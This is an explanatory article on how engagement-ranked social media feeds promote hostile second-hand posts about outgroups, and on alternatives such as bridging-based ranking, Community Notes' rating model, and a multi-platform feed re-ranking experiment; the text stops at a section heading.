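# Designing recommender systems that introduce users to other people instead of showing them opinions about those people

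## How engagement-ranked feeds come to show opinions about people

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a service sees. On social media it mostly orders posts into a feed, the column of text, pictures and videos that people scroll through on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Similar software can recommend people instead of posts, as dating apps do.

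Most large platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, placing posts higher when they seem likely to draw more recorded user actions, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. People often complain that users then learn about strangers mainly from those who dislike them. For example, someone can read about the opposing party every day, but almost entirely in posts by members of their own party who despise it. Psychologists call the group a person identifies with the ingroup, and a group the person sees as the other side the outgroup.

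Researchers have proposed ranking posts by the approval they win from groups that usually disagree. A more radical idea is to recommend people to each other, so that those who differ end up talking. Either design would have to operate alongside feeds that companies have tuned for years to hold attention, and it is far from clear that users would choose it. Whether they would depends largely on what the existing feeds do and why.

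### How a feed picks its posts

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) estimates that Twitter's roughly 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, of which each user reads a few hundred. So a platform removes plainly illegal material, gathers candidate posts, ranks them, and places advertisements between them.

X has published the code that does this for its main feed, For You. According to X, the candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from strangers, whose posts a model retrieves from the whole platform. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian security news site, says the company added the working weights of its ranking formula on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), one reader's walk through that release, counts a few thousand candidates each time the system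 builds a feed from scratch, and about sixty predictions for each candidate. These include how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it, or follow or mute its author, and how many seconds the user will spend on it.

The system then turns the predictions into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post (or, for time spent, a predicted amount), and each w is the weight X gives that action. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. X adjusts the sums a little, for instance by cutting the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter and thinning out runs of posts by one author. It then takes the top 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the rest as spares in case a last check removes some.

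The platform records whatever the user does next and trains its models on such records. The user's replies therefore change later predictions, which determine what the user is shown and can reply to. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

The weight on reports multiplies the predicted chance that this particular user will report the post. The formula doesn't count reports that other people have made, so a claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is wrong. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance is tiny and would barely affect the score without a large weight.

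The weights also change. In the version Twitter first published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, as New York University's CSMaP noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. By early December 2026, the weight on a predicted like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on the predicted chance that a user would tap "not interested" was −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026). Mick also found a new rule under which X would stop counting predicted replies for posts it labels as fishing for replies, though he couldn't confirm that the rule was live. If it is, X now treats some replies as a poor sign of what people want.

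Published code is also limited as evidence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (2023) that the trained models and the data behind them stay private. An outsider can read the formula and still not know which posts it ranks higher. Finding out requires examining real feeds.

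### A small invented example

Dana, a hypothetical driver in a town that is arguing about bicycle lanes, is fed up with cyclists. Either of two posts could fill a place in Dana's feed. In one, another driver shares a clip of a man cycling through a red light and mocks cyclists. In the other, a nurse describes cycling home from night shifts along a road with no bicycle lane. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the probabilities are made up.

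| Action | Weight | Mocking post: chance | Mocking post: points | Nurse's post: chance | Nurse's post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 16% | 0.080 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy link | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.403 | | 0.147 |

Dana is more likely to like the nurse's post, but the mocking post still scores much higher because of replies and copied links, which people use to join in or pass a joke along. Reports could reverse the order, but Dana's chance of reporting the mocking post would have to rise from 0.02% to about 0.13%, and people seldom report jokes about the other side.

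The adjustments widen the gap. Dana doesn't follow the nurse, so the stranger discount lowers the nurse's score to 0.11. If Dana and the mocking driver follow each other, X can raise the weight on replies from 5 to 20, which lifts the mocking post's score to about 1.0. X presumably meant that bonus to encourage conversation between friends, but in this case it encourages them to talk about cyclists.

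Then Dana replies. In the next model, Dana's estimated chance of replying to such posts rises from, say, 4% to 6%, which adds another tenth of a point to the next such post's score at the ordinary weight. The driver who posted the clip notices the replies and looks for more clips. This can happen even if nobody at the company dislikes cyclists.

### Three ways to meet a group

The two posts differ in whether the author belongs to the group the post is about. The formula doesn't account for this, because all its terms are about what the reader might do. The driver's post is a second-hand account, in which someone outside a group describes it or comments on it. The nurse's is a first-person account, in which a member of the group talks about their own life or views and the user reads or watches without replying. If Dana and the nurse had started talking, that would have been direct contact,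 a two-way exchange with a member of another group, online or in person.

The difference matters because the person who picks the facts shapes what Dana learns. The mocking driver picked the red light from everything cyclists did that week, for an audience of drivers. The nurse isn't impartial either, but she brings up things no driver would think to mention, such as what the road is like at six in the morning. In direct contact, Dana can ask the nurse why she doesn't take the bus, and the nurse can find out what Dana's grievance actually is, which may have little to do with her.

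These categories overlap. A cyclist who posts a rant about drivers gives both a first-person account of their own views and a second-hand account of drivers. If a cyclist answers Dana's reply under the mocking post, that is direct contact, though it is a poor kind and happens in front of an audience. The distinction is still useful for sorting the proposed remedies. Re-ranking posts can replace second-hand accounts with first-person ones, but direct contact requires someone to reply or make an introduction.

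Feeds used to be full of first-person accounts, mostly from people the user already knew, but that has largely ended. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Both figures come from Meta's internal data for January 2025.

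Original posts by friends make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's main feed and 5% of what they see in Instagram's. One of Meta's own breakdowns puts the Facebook figure at 25%, possibly because it counts posts that friends reshare. Short videos by strangers, which software picks to suit the user's interests, now fill most of both feeds.

Much of the court's explanation concerns smartphones, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% owned by 2024. People took to group chats, which they preferred to posting for a thousand acquaintances, and mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video anywhere. Users now post less in public and share more in private messages.

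These figures cover all content, including cookery and football, and don't measure how much of it concerns an outgroup. They are still relevant to whether an alternative could compete. A design that fills the screen with unfamiliar people would displace fewer friends than one might expect, because most of the screen already shows strangers, though the user never speaks to them.

### What the feeds favour

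The best-known early evidence that hostility spreads easily concerns sharing. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) collected 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. In each post, they counted emotional words and references to liberals or conservatives, identifying the references from lists of politicians' names and labels such as "left-wing". They then estimated how each kind of word was associated with sharing, controlling for factors such as the account's number of followers.

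Each additional word about the political outgroup was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that a post was shared. Users shared posts about the outgroup roughly twice as often as posts about the ingroup. The association was about 4.8 times as strong as that for negative emotional words, and it was larger for politicians' posts (65% to 180% per word) than for news outlets' posts (29% to 57%). On Facebook, such words also predicted "angry" and "haha" reactions. The most popular tweets from both conservative and liberal outlets included second-hand accounts of politicians. A conservative outlet promised readers "Joe Biden's latest brain freeze", and a liberal outlet said that Mike Pence had "blatantly lied".

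Rathje and colleagues note that their results are correlational, come from the years before the 2020 election, and can't separate the effects of users' behaviour from those of the platforms' ranking. The word lists also consist largely of politicians' names, so the study is mostly about famous opponents, and contempt for a senator may spread differently from contempt for a neighbour. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) examined 43,932 headlines to try to get beyond correlation, and found that negative wording and the naming of groups each add to the attention a headline gets.

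*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what Twitter's ranking contributes by comparing the same users' feeds with and without it. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which list each came from.

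Ranked tweets expressed more hostility to an outgroup than tweets in the chronological list, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary). That is a modest shift, which would put the average ranked tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones if the scores followed a bell curve. The differences in anger were larger. Among political tweets, authors' anger was 0.75 SD higher and readers' own anger 0.37 SD higher. Ranked tweets also left people feeling worse about their political outgroup (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their ingroup (by 0.08 SD). The team had registered its hypotheses in advance, and the pattern held when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets instead of the readers.

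People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University and one of Rathje's co-authors, compared this to a car crash in an interview for the Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026). Drivers slow down to look at a wreck, but that doesn't mean they want more wrecks on the road.

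Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see such tweets. Anger and partisanship went down, but almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets by the outgroup and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the outgroup stayed about as common as before. A feed that gave Dana exactly what Dana asks for may therefore drop the nurse first. The pool of tweets was tiny, and half of it had come through the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people, on reflection, want to see more of the outgroup.

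X has changed a lot since 2023, and the closest study to an update measures something different, which is how well posts match users' values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. Software then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. Among those same posts, the correlation was −0.15 for the ones X's ranking promoted. It was clearly negative for Democrats (−0.23) and near zero for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

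Epstein and colleagues suspect that users who argue with objectionable posts may be shown more of them, because X weighted replies heavily. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. It consists of 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and no experiment has tested the mechanism yet. A post can also conflict with a user's values without being hostile to a group. X may have changed its algorithm since the study, though the only evidence so far is a statement by Nikita Bier, its former head of product. According to *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Bier said after the study appeared that the company had changed the algorithm and cut rage-provoking recommendations to about a tenth.

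### Dislike and mistaken pictures

Someone who reads such a feed could come to dislike the outgroup more or to believe false things about it, and these two effects need separate measures.

Affective polarization is the usual term for dislike of the opposing political side relative to liking for one's own. Surveys commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. A person who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Rathje and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the gap in the United States has grown mainly because ratings of the other party fell. By 2020 the gap was at its widest in forty years.

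Mistaken beliefs can arise before any ranking happens, because a small share of accounts writes most political posts. Van Bavel told the Sustainable Media Center that about 10% of American accounts produce 97% of political posts. If so, the average account in that tenth writes roughly 290 times as many political posts as the average account among the rest. He added that these accounts sit at the political extremes, and that the more extreme they are, the more hostile they are. He calls the result false polarization, in which people think the country is hopelessly split because those who agree with one another hardly ever post. The 97% figure covers political posts of every tone. His remark about extremity suggests that hostile posts are at least as concentrated, but the figure doesn't measure them separately.

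Readers also think the author of a post is angrier than the author is, and over many posts this gives them an exaggerated idea of how much the groups hate each other. William Brady and colleagues reported both effects in a 2023 paper, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*.

These effects combine in Dana's town. Most cyclists never post about cycling. The few who do are the angriest, and Dana thinks they are even angrier than they are. The feed then ranks their posts higher when a driver has held them up for ridicule. Dana's picture of cyclists could be badly wrong even if the feed contains no false statements. A chronological feed would leave much of this error in place, because it wouldn't change who posts or how readers judge tone.

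### How much of this the feed causes

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe a possible loop in which what people engage with affects what the system shows them, what it shows them affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found some evidence for each link. Automated accounts that watch partisan videos get more partisan videos. Political advertising and cable news shift opinions a little. People engage somewhat more with what they agree with, although strong partisans also spend a surprising amount of time on the other side's material. They did not find a study that measured all the links in the same way on a real platform and showed that they form a loop.

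*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, gives a mathematical model of how the loop might keep strengthening a user's tastes. A list of numbers u stands for the user's tastes and a list x for an item's features. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score s, which the system uses to predict the chance of a like. The model's central assumption is that the user's true chance of liking the item is slightly above the prediction when s is positive and slightly below it when s is negative. Each time the system corrects its estimate towards the user, the user's tastes have shifted slightly again. The paper proves that, given enough variety among the items, u grows in magnitude at every step, so the system and the user never settle into a stable balance.

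The proof holds only if people drift the way it assumes, which is uncertain. Stray and colleagues expect real feedback loops to level off, because users have limited time, also hear from friends and family, and often get some deliberate variety from the system. Kalimeris and colleagues report that when Facebook reduced users' exposure to potentially objectionable videos in a large experiment, engagement rose by up to 2%, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to compete with current feeds.

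The best-supported causal claim is that Twitter's ranking itself adds anger and hostility to what people see. Milli and colleagues compared two lists of tweets for the same person at the same time, so that person's choice of whom to follow can't explain the difference. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, which limits how far the exact effect sizes generalise. Participants also said that reading the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the outgroup, but the audit can't show whether that feeling outlasted the survey.

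Experiments that altered people's feeds for weeks suggest that ranking may not change affective polarization, or not measurably. Milli and colleagues report that Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on it when they changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram in a study of up to three months. Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, according to a summary in Nature Asia (2026). Some political opinions shifted, but affective polarization did not change significantly, according to the study's abstract, which LaStoria (2026) quotes in *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms*.

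The remaining evidence is correlational. Hostile posts get more shares, extreme accounts post more, and Americans' dislike of the other party rose while social media spread. But Rathje and colleagues also cite work in which polarization grew most among older people, who use social media least. The causal evidence is weaker for mistaken beliefs about the other side than for dislike. The null results just described are about warmth, and a person's feeling-thermometer rating can stay the same while their idea of the other side becomes steadily less accurate.

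All these designs would miss ranking's effect on what people post. An experimenter who changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else's unchanged, so authors' sense of what earns replies stays the same. If drivers in Dana's town have learned from ranking to post clips of red lights, those clips appear in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds would understate the effect of ranking.

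## Ranking posts by approval from opposing groups

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) starts from the idea that if people learn from a feed what gets replies, a better feed has to change what gets replies. Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, sees recommender systems as a reward structure for society because they direct attention, which politicians, journalists and entertainers can turn into money, power or status. He argues that a chronological feed doesn't avoid the problem, because most of the attention then goes to whoever posts most. Letting users pick their own ranking probably doesn't either, since one reader's choice barely changes what a politician gains from insulting opponents.

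His alternative is bridging-based ranking, which favours items valued by people who usually disagree, or items that seem likely to improve relations between groups. He imagines two articles about immigration, one that leaves readers ranting and scrolling and another that helps opposing sides understand each other. An engagement ranking would probably put the first article on top, while a bridging ranking would put the second there.

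Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extended the idea to other things that direct attention, such as online consultations and the people who run citizens' assemblies. They want more mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate without all having to agree. A bridging system can work even if two sides fight over immigration for decades, as long as they come to understand each other better.

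No platform can directly measure how each post affects users' views of the other side, so designers usually rely on diverse approval, which is approval from people who normally disagree. A platform could also survey users about the other side soon after they read a post, or use software to detect contempt in the text.

### Counting groups instead of people

Suppose 1,000 users, 800 in group L and 200 in group R, see the same posts. The table shows how three invented posts do under different ways of counting.

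| Post | Share of L who like it | Share of R who like it | Total likes | Average of the two shares | Lower of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 740 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 100% | 30% | 860 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Post A gets more likes than post B, 740 to 600, because group L is four times the size of group R. Averaging the two groups' approval rates instead puts B ahead, 0.6 to 0.5, without anyone having to judge what the posts say.

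Ranking by the average lets strong approval from one group make up for weak approval from the other. Everyone in L likes post C and most of R doesn't, yet it beats B. A designer who wants approval from both sides can instead rank by the lower of the two groups' approval shares, which puts B well ahead.

This ranking method assumes that the system has already sorted its users into groups. Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used in policymaking, clusters participants by how they vote on each other's statements, then promotes statements that win agreement across the clusters. Sorting users is harder on a social media platform, because few people state a party in their profile and the divide that matters may not be between parties. In Dana's town, it is between drivers and cyclists.

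### Inferring viewpoints from ratings

Community Notes, a feature of X, manages without any groups. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. When Twitter launched the feature in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, which a large like-minded crowd could supply. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as a sum:

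predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is an overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The user intercept iᵤ is high for lenient raters. The two factors, fᵤ for the user and fₙ for the note, are positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The scale has no preset meaning. The software calculates the positions that best account for who rated what, and in American data they tend to follow politics. The item intercept iₙ is the appeal that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and it serves as the bridging score.

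The same formula works for posts A and B, with likes in place of helpful ratings. Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, nobody is especially lenient, and L and R are at +1 and −1 on the scale. Post A then has a factor of 0.4 and an intercept of 0, since 0.5 + 0.4 gives L's 90% and 0.5 − 0.4 gives R's 10%, so viewpoint explains all of its success. Post B has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.1, so it again ranks above A, this time without anyone labelling the groups.

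That result depends on the zero of the scale lying midway between the groups. If it lay at the average user instead, L would be at 0.4 and R at −1.6. Post A's intercept would then be 0.24, and the majority's favourite would rank first again. The ratings alone can't determine where zero belongs, because both placements predict them equally well.

Two penalties determine how far the software attributes ratings to viewpoint rather than to a note's general appeal. The software minimizes prediction errors plus a penalty on large values: 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the intercept penalty is five times as heavy, the software explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it attributes anything to general appeal. To get a high intercept, a note needs favourable ratings from people at different points on the viewpoint scale. Wojcik and colleagues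 chose this cautious approach because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one, and because half of the notes had four ratings or fewer.

In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept reached 0.40, which in the toy example would require about 90% approval on both sides. The software then compared raters' early ratings with the labels from this first pass, dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66% of them, and recalculated. This test and a similar one for people who had written notes removed about half of the raters, presumably including many careless people and some whose views were merely unusual.

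Most proposed notes are never published. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, reports on a study that put the unpublished share above 90%. Social Media Today mentions two lower estimates, 85% of all notes and 73% of notes on political topics. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, considers the high bar for publication a strength. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say that many proposed notes are not very good, and that a note one side rejects wouldn't inform that side anyway.

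The approval that the method finds partly carries over to people who never rated anything. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in December 2021 and found that the new method's notes seemed more helpful than those of simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a second survey the following April, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, against close to half of Republicans. So a note that opposing raters agree on can still please one party far more than the other. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a system that also looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, and uses only their past ratings to identify them.

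Community Notes gives each note a single score for everyone, while feeds are personal, so a feed has to combine such a score with its personalized ranking. The simplest way is to multiply the bridging score by a weight and add it to the existing sum. In Dana's feed, the post mocking cyclists scored 0.403 and the nurse's post scored 0.147. If their bridging scores were 0 and 0.1, like those of A and B, the nurse's post would rank first once the new weight exceeded about 2.6. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that the same recommender system can bridge or polarize depending on the weight someone chooses.

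### Predicting reactions from the text

People have to see a post before they can rate it, which is a practical drawback of ratings. A language model can assess a post as soon as it appears.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a version of this that ran on X, Facebook and Reddit from October 2024. The researchers asked a language model whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would each find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A post counted as bridging if it scored at least 3 with both. Whenever a participant loaded a feed, the software replaced every post about politics or social issues with a bridging post on those topics. The replacements had to be recent and new to that participant, and no source could supply more than one at a time. If these posts made up less than 15% of the feed, the software added more.

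The researchers didn't systematically validate the scorer, so it isn't clear how well the simulated Republican and Democrat matched real ones. A model could easily give high scores to posts that sound moderate rather than posts that both sides value. People writing posts might also test drafts on a similar model until one scored well. Someone could game the rating method too, by setting up fake accounts that appear to disagree and then using them to endorse the same post.

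Ovadya preferred methods based on patterns of reaction because, in 2022, software handled many languages poorly, often those spoken in the regions where he thought recommendations did the most harm. Language models have improved greatly since then, but reactions still have the advantage of coming from the people in question. Language models can, however, be used to detect qualities that approval doesn't measure. For example, they could distinguish a post that both sides like because it is fair from one they like because it shows a puppy.

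### X's pilot

X has tried diverse approval on ordinary posts, but only in a pilot. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* reported in June 2025 that a very small number of American Community Notes contributors would start to see a prompt under some posts in their main feeds. X did not notify these contributors. It used its rating data to choose some with differing viewpoints and chose the rest at random. It used early likes to decide where to place the prompts.

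Contributors who tapped the prompt could choose from responses that included "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me", according to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*. Participants also got a separate feed of posts to rate.

Nothing changed for other users. X said the ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach, though they might one day help "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree. The pilot's immediate purpose was to gather data for an open-source algorithm that could find such posts. But Keith Coleman, the X vice-president in charge of the project, told Axios that it could change the world, and that X's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues".

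On 24 July 2025, X announced a further stage in a statement to participants, which The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* carried. X doesn't seem to have published any results since then. Mick's account of the December 2026 update to the ranking code mentions no score for approval across perspectives, but this is weak evidence that the code lacks one, because he mostly describes what had changed that week.

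Mick did find a different remedy in the code, which X had built but not switched on. Under this rule, a stranger's post would lose 70% of its score if people reposted it more than 7 times for every 100 likes it got, or clicked its links unusually often. X's name for this pattern is "negativity". The rule might demote the clip of the red light, but it would also demote a stranger's urgent flood warning, and it doesn't depend on who approves of a post.

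### Why controversial topics sink

The agreement that Coleman hopes to find may be mostly about uncontroversial things. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook. A naive form of bridging could improve the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

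Suppose 80% of drivers and 80% of cyclists in Dana's town like a typical cat video. Posts about bicycle lanes get an average of 35% across the two groups, since one side or the other usually objects. The nurse's post gets 50% from each, which is excellent for its topic, but it still comes below the typical cat video in a single list ranked by diverse approval. The best attempts to discuss cycling therefore sink along with the hostile posts, and the town's main argument disappears from view.

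Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging topic-aware if a platform wants to keep topics represented. A simple way would be to subtract each topic's average score from the score of each post in it. The nurse's post would then score 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 and the typical cat video 0, so the nurse's post would rank first. Another way would be to fix each topic's share of the feed and use the bridging score only to choose posts within a topic. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did something close to this by replacing political and social posts only with others of the same broad kind.

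Either way, someone has to draw the boundaries between topics. If the topics are broad, posts that everyone agrees with will still outrank posts on contested issues within each topic. For example, if "local politics" is a single topic, complaints about potholes will beat posts about bicycle lanes. If the topics are narrow, the platform has to decide how much of the feed to give each dispute, which it can't determine from approval counts.

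Coleman says that most of the Community Notes people see deal with highly controversial subjects such as elections, immigration and abortion. This need not contradict the finding, because a note appears under a post that is already in circulation and does not have to compete with posts on uncontroversial subjects such as cats. Notes also tend to win agreement on narrow facts. Baxter's example is a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago and not the current conflict. People who disagree about the war can agree on the date of a video, but a feed also has to rank opinions about the war. DiResta (2026) concludes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that consensus "has its limits" even on matters of fact.

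Topic-aware ranking doesn't address an older objection about who gets heard within a topic. Many causes begin with little support outside the group that needs them, so a ranking that requires approval from opponents would hold them back when they most need attention. Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging could hamper necessary activism, and he calls for research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict, which nobody has a formula for yet.

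As Ovadya and Thorburn note, people on the left and the right may also share a prejudice against a small minority, and a post expressing it would then count as a bridge. The Birdwatch method is especially vulnerable to this because Wojcik and colleagues used a scale with a single dimension. If the main divide in Dana's town is between left and right, drivers on both sides may enjoy the red-light clip, and the software would then raise the post mocking cyclists because people across the political spectrum approve of it.

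### The person behind the post

In that case, the top-ranked post would be a second-hand account that both parties liked. Ranking by diverse approval, like X's current formula, does not depend on whether a post's author belongs to the group the post describes.

Ovadya says the goal is not to push content "from the other side" at people, and he cites evidence that doing so can increase polarization. One of his diagrams shows the feed of a man who supports a green party. The top post comes from someone outside his party, but it ranks first because members of both parties liked it, and another supporter of his party could just as well have written it.

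People are now barely visible in Community Notes. Names originally appeared beside the notes, but contributors told the designers that they didn't want theirs attached to a correction of the president. X made the notes anonymous, and the team came to believe that notes work better when readers judge them by their sources. By October 2026, according to DiResta, six AI notewriters run by X dominated the system. A reader can now see a note that people on both sides approve of but no person wrote. This hardly matters for checking the date of a video, but such a note doesn't introduce the reader to anyone on the other side.

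Posts in a feed usually have visible authors, and a topic-aware system might show Dana the nurse's post. Dana would then read a first-person account instead of a joke about cyclists, which is an improvement. But the system would show her the post because drivers liked it. If the nurse next demanded that the town remove a row of parking spaces to make room for a bike lane, that post would probably fail the test, even though this is the change she wants. Over a few months, Dana would get to know cyclists through the posts that drivers like. This could correct an exaggerated idea of how hostile cyclists are but still leave her with little idea of what they want or why.

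Showing who approved of a post can also be informative. If a cyclist criticises people who ride through red lights, and a label shows that most cyclists who saw the post liked it, Dana learns something about cyclists in general that no single author could show. The label would have to name the group that approved, because Dana would learn very little from "Popular with people who disagree".

Ranking posts by approval from opposing groups does less to encourage conversation. X's heavy weight on replies helps quarrels to spread, but it does favour posts that people answer. A post can earn a high diverse-approval score from likes on both sides even if nobody replies. A platform that shifted weight from replies to approval could have a friendlier feed in which drivers and cyclists talk to each other even less than before.

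## What happened when researchers re-ranked real feeds

A friendlier feed is worth having only if people keep opening it and it changes how they feel about each other. Researchers can test both without a platform's permission with a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages on the user's computer.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes the largest test of this kind. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and several dozen colleagues tested changes to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included a presidential election and inauguration. Whenever a participant opened a feed, a browser extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the team's server, which could reorder the posts, delete some or add others. The control group's posts came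 back unchanged. The server took half a second to answer every request, so the delay was the same for all participants.

Everyone else got one of five rankings for the whole experiment. Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by tone. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, scored each one for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and those with the highest average went to the top. A second ranking, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also took off points for hostility:

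score = B − ½P − ½T

B averages the scores for the six good qualities. P averages the scores for divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating. T averages the scores for insults, threats, attacks on someone's identity and general toxicity. If the nurse's post scored 0.5 on B and 0.05 on both P and T, its total would be 0.45. The clip mocking cyclists might score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of −0.35. Personal stories earn points, so both rankings slightly favour first-person accounts, but a driver's story about a near miss with a cyclist would earn the same points.

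Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed. Some replacements were posts that GPT-4o, a language model, labeled ideologically surprising, such as one in which a Democratic politician rejects reparations for African Americans. Others took a position the user didn't share but came from a source the user usually agreed with, or the reverse.

Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services rate as reliable, and these made up at most 15% of what a user saw in a day. It drew equally on left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and took half of its posts from moderate ones.

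The table shows how each group differed from the control group. A dagger marks differences that would arise less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
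| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall, on a measure that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties, which averaged about 40 points, narrowed by 1.5 points, just short of significance at the 5% level. Roughly half of the overall change came from people cooling towards their own party, and neither the cooling nor the warming towards the other party is significant by itself. The estimates for all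 five rankings are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the data can't show that any one ranking works better than another.

Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. The team found no change in empathy for the other party, well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who got Add News. It also found no change in how much violence participants thought the other party would support, which was the survey's main measure of misperceptions about opponents. Challenging Stereotypes was designed to correct exaggerated ideas about the other side, but any effect it had on this belief was slightly in the wrong direction.

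### Time spent and satisfaction

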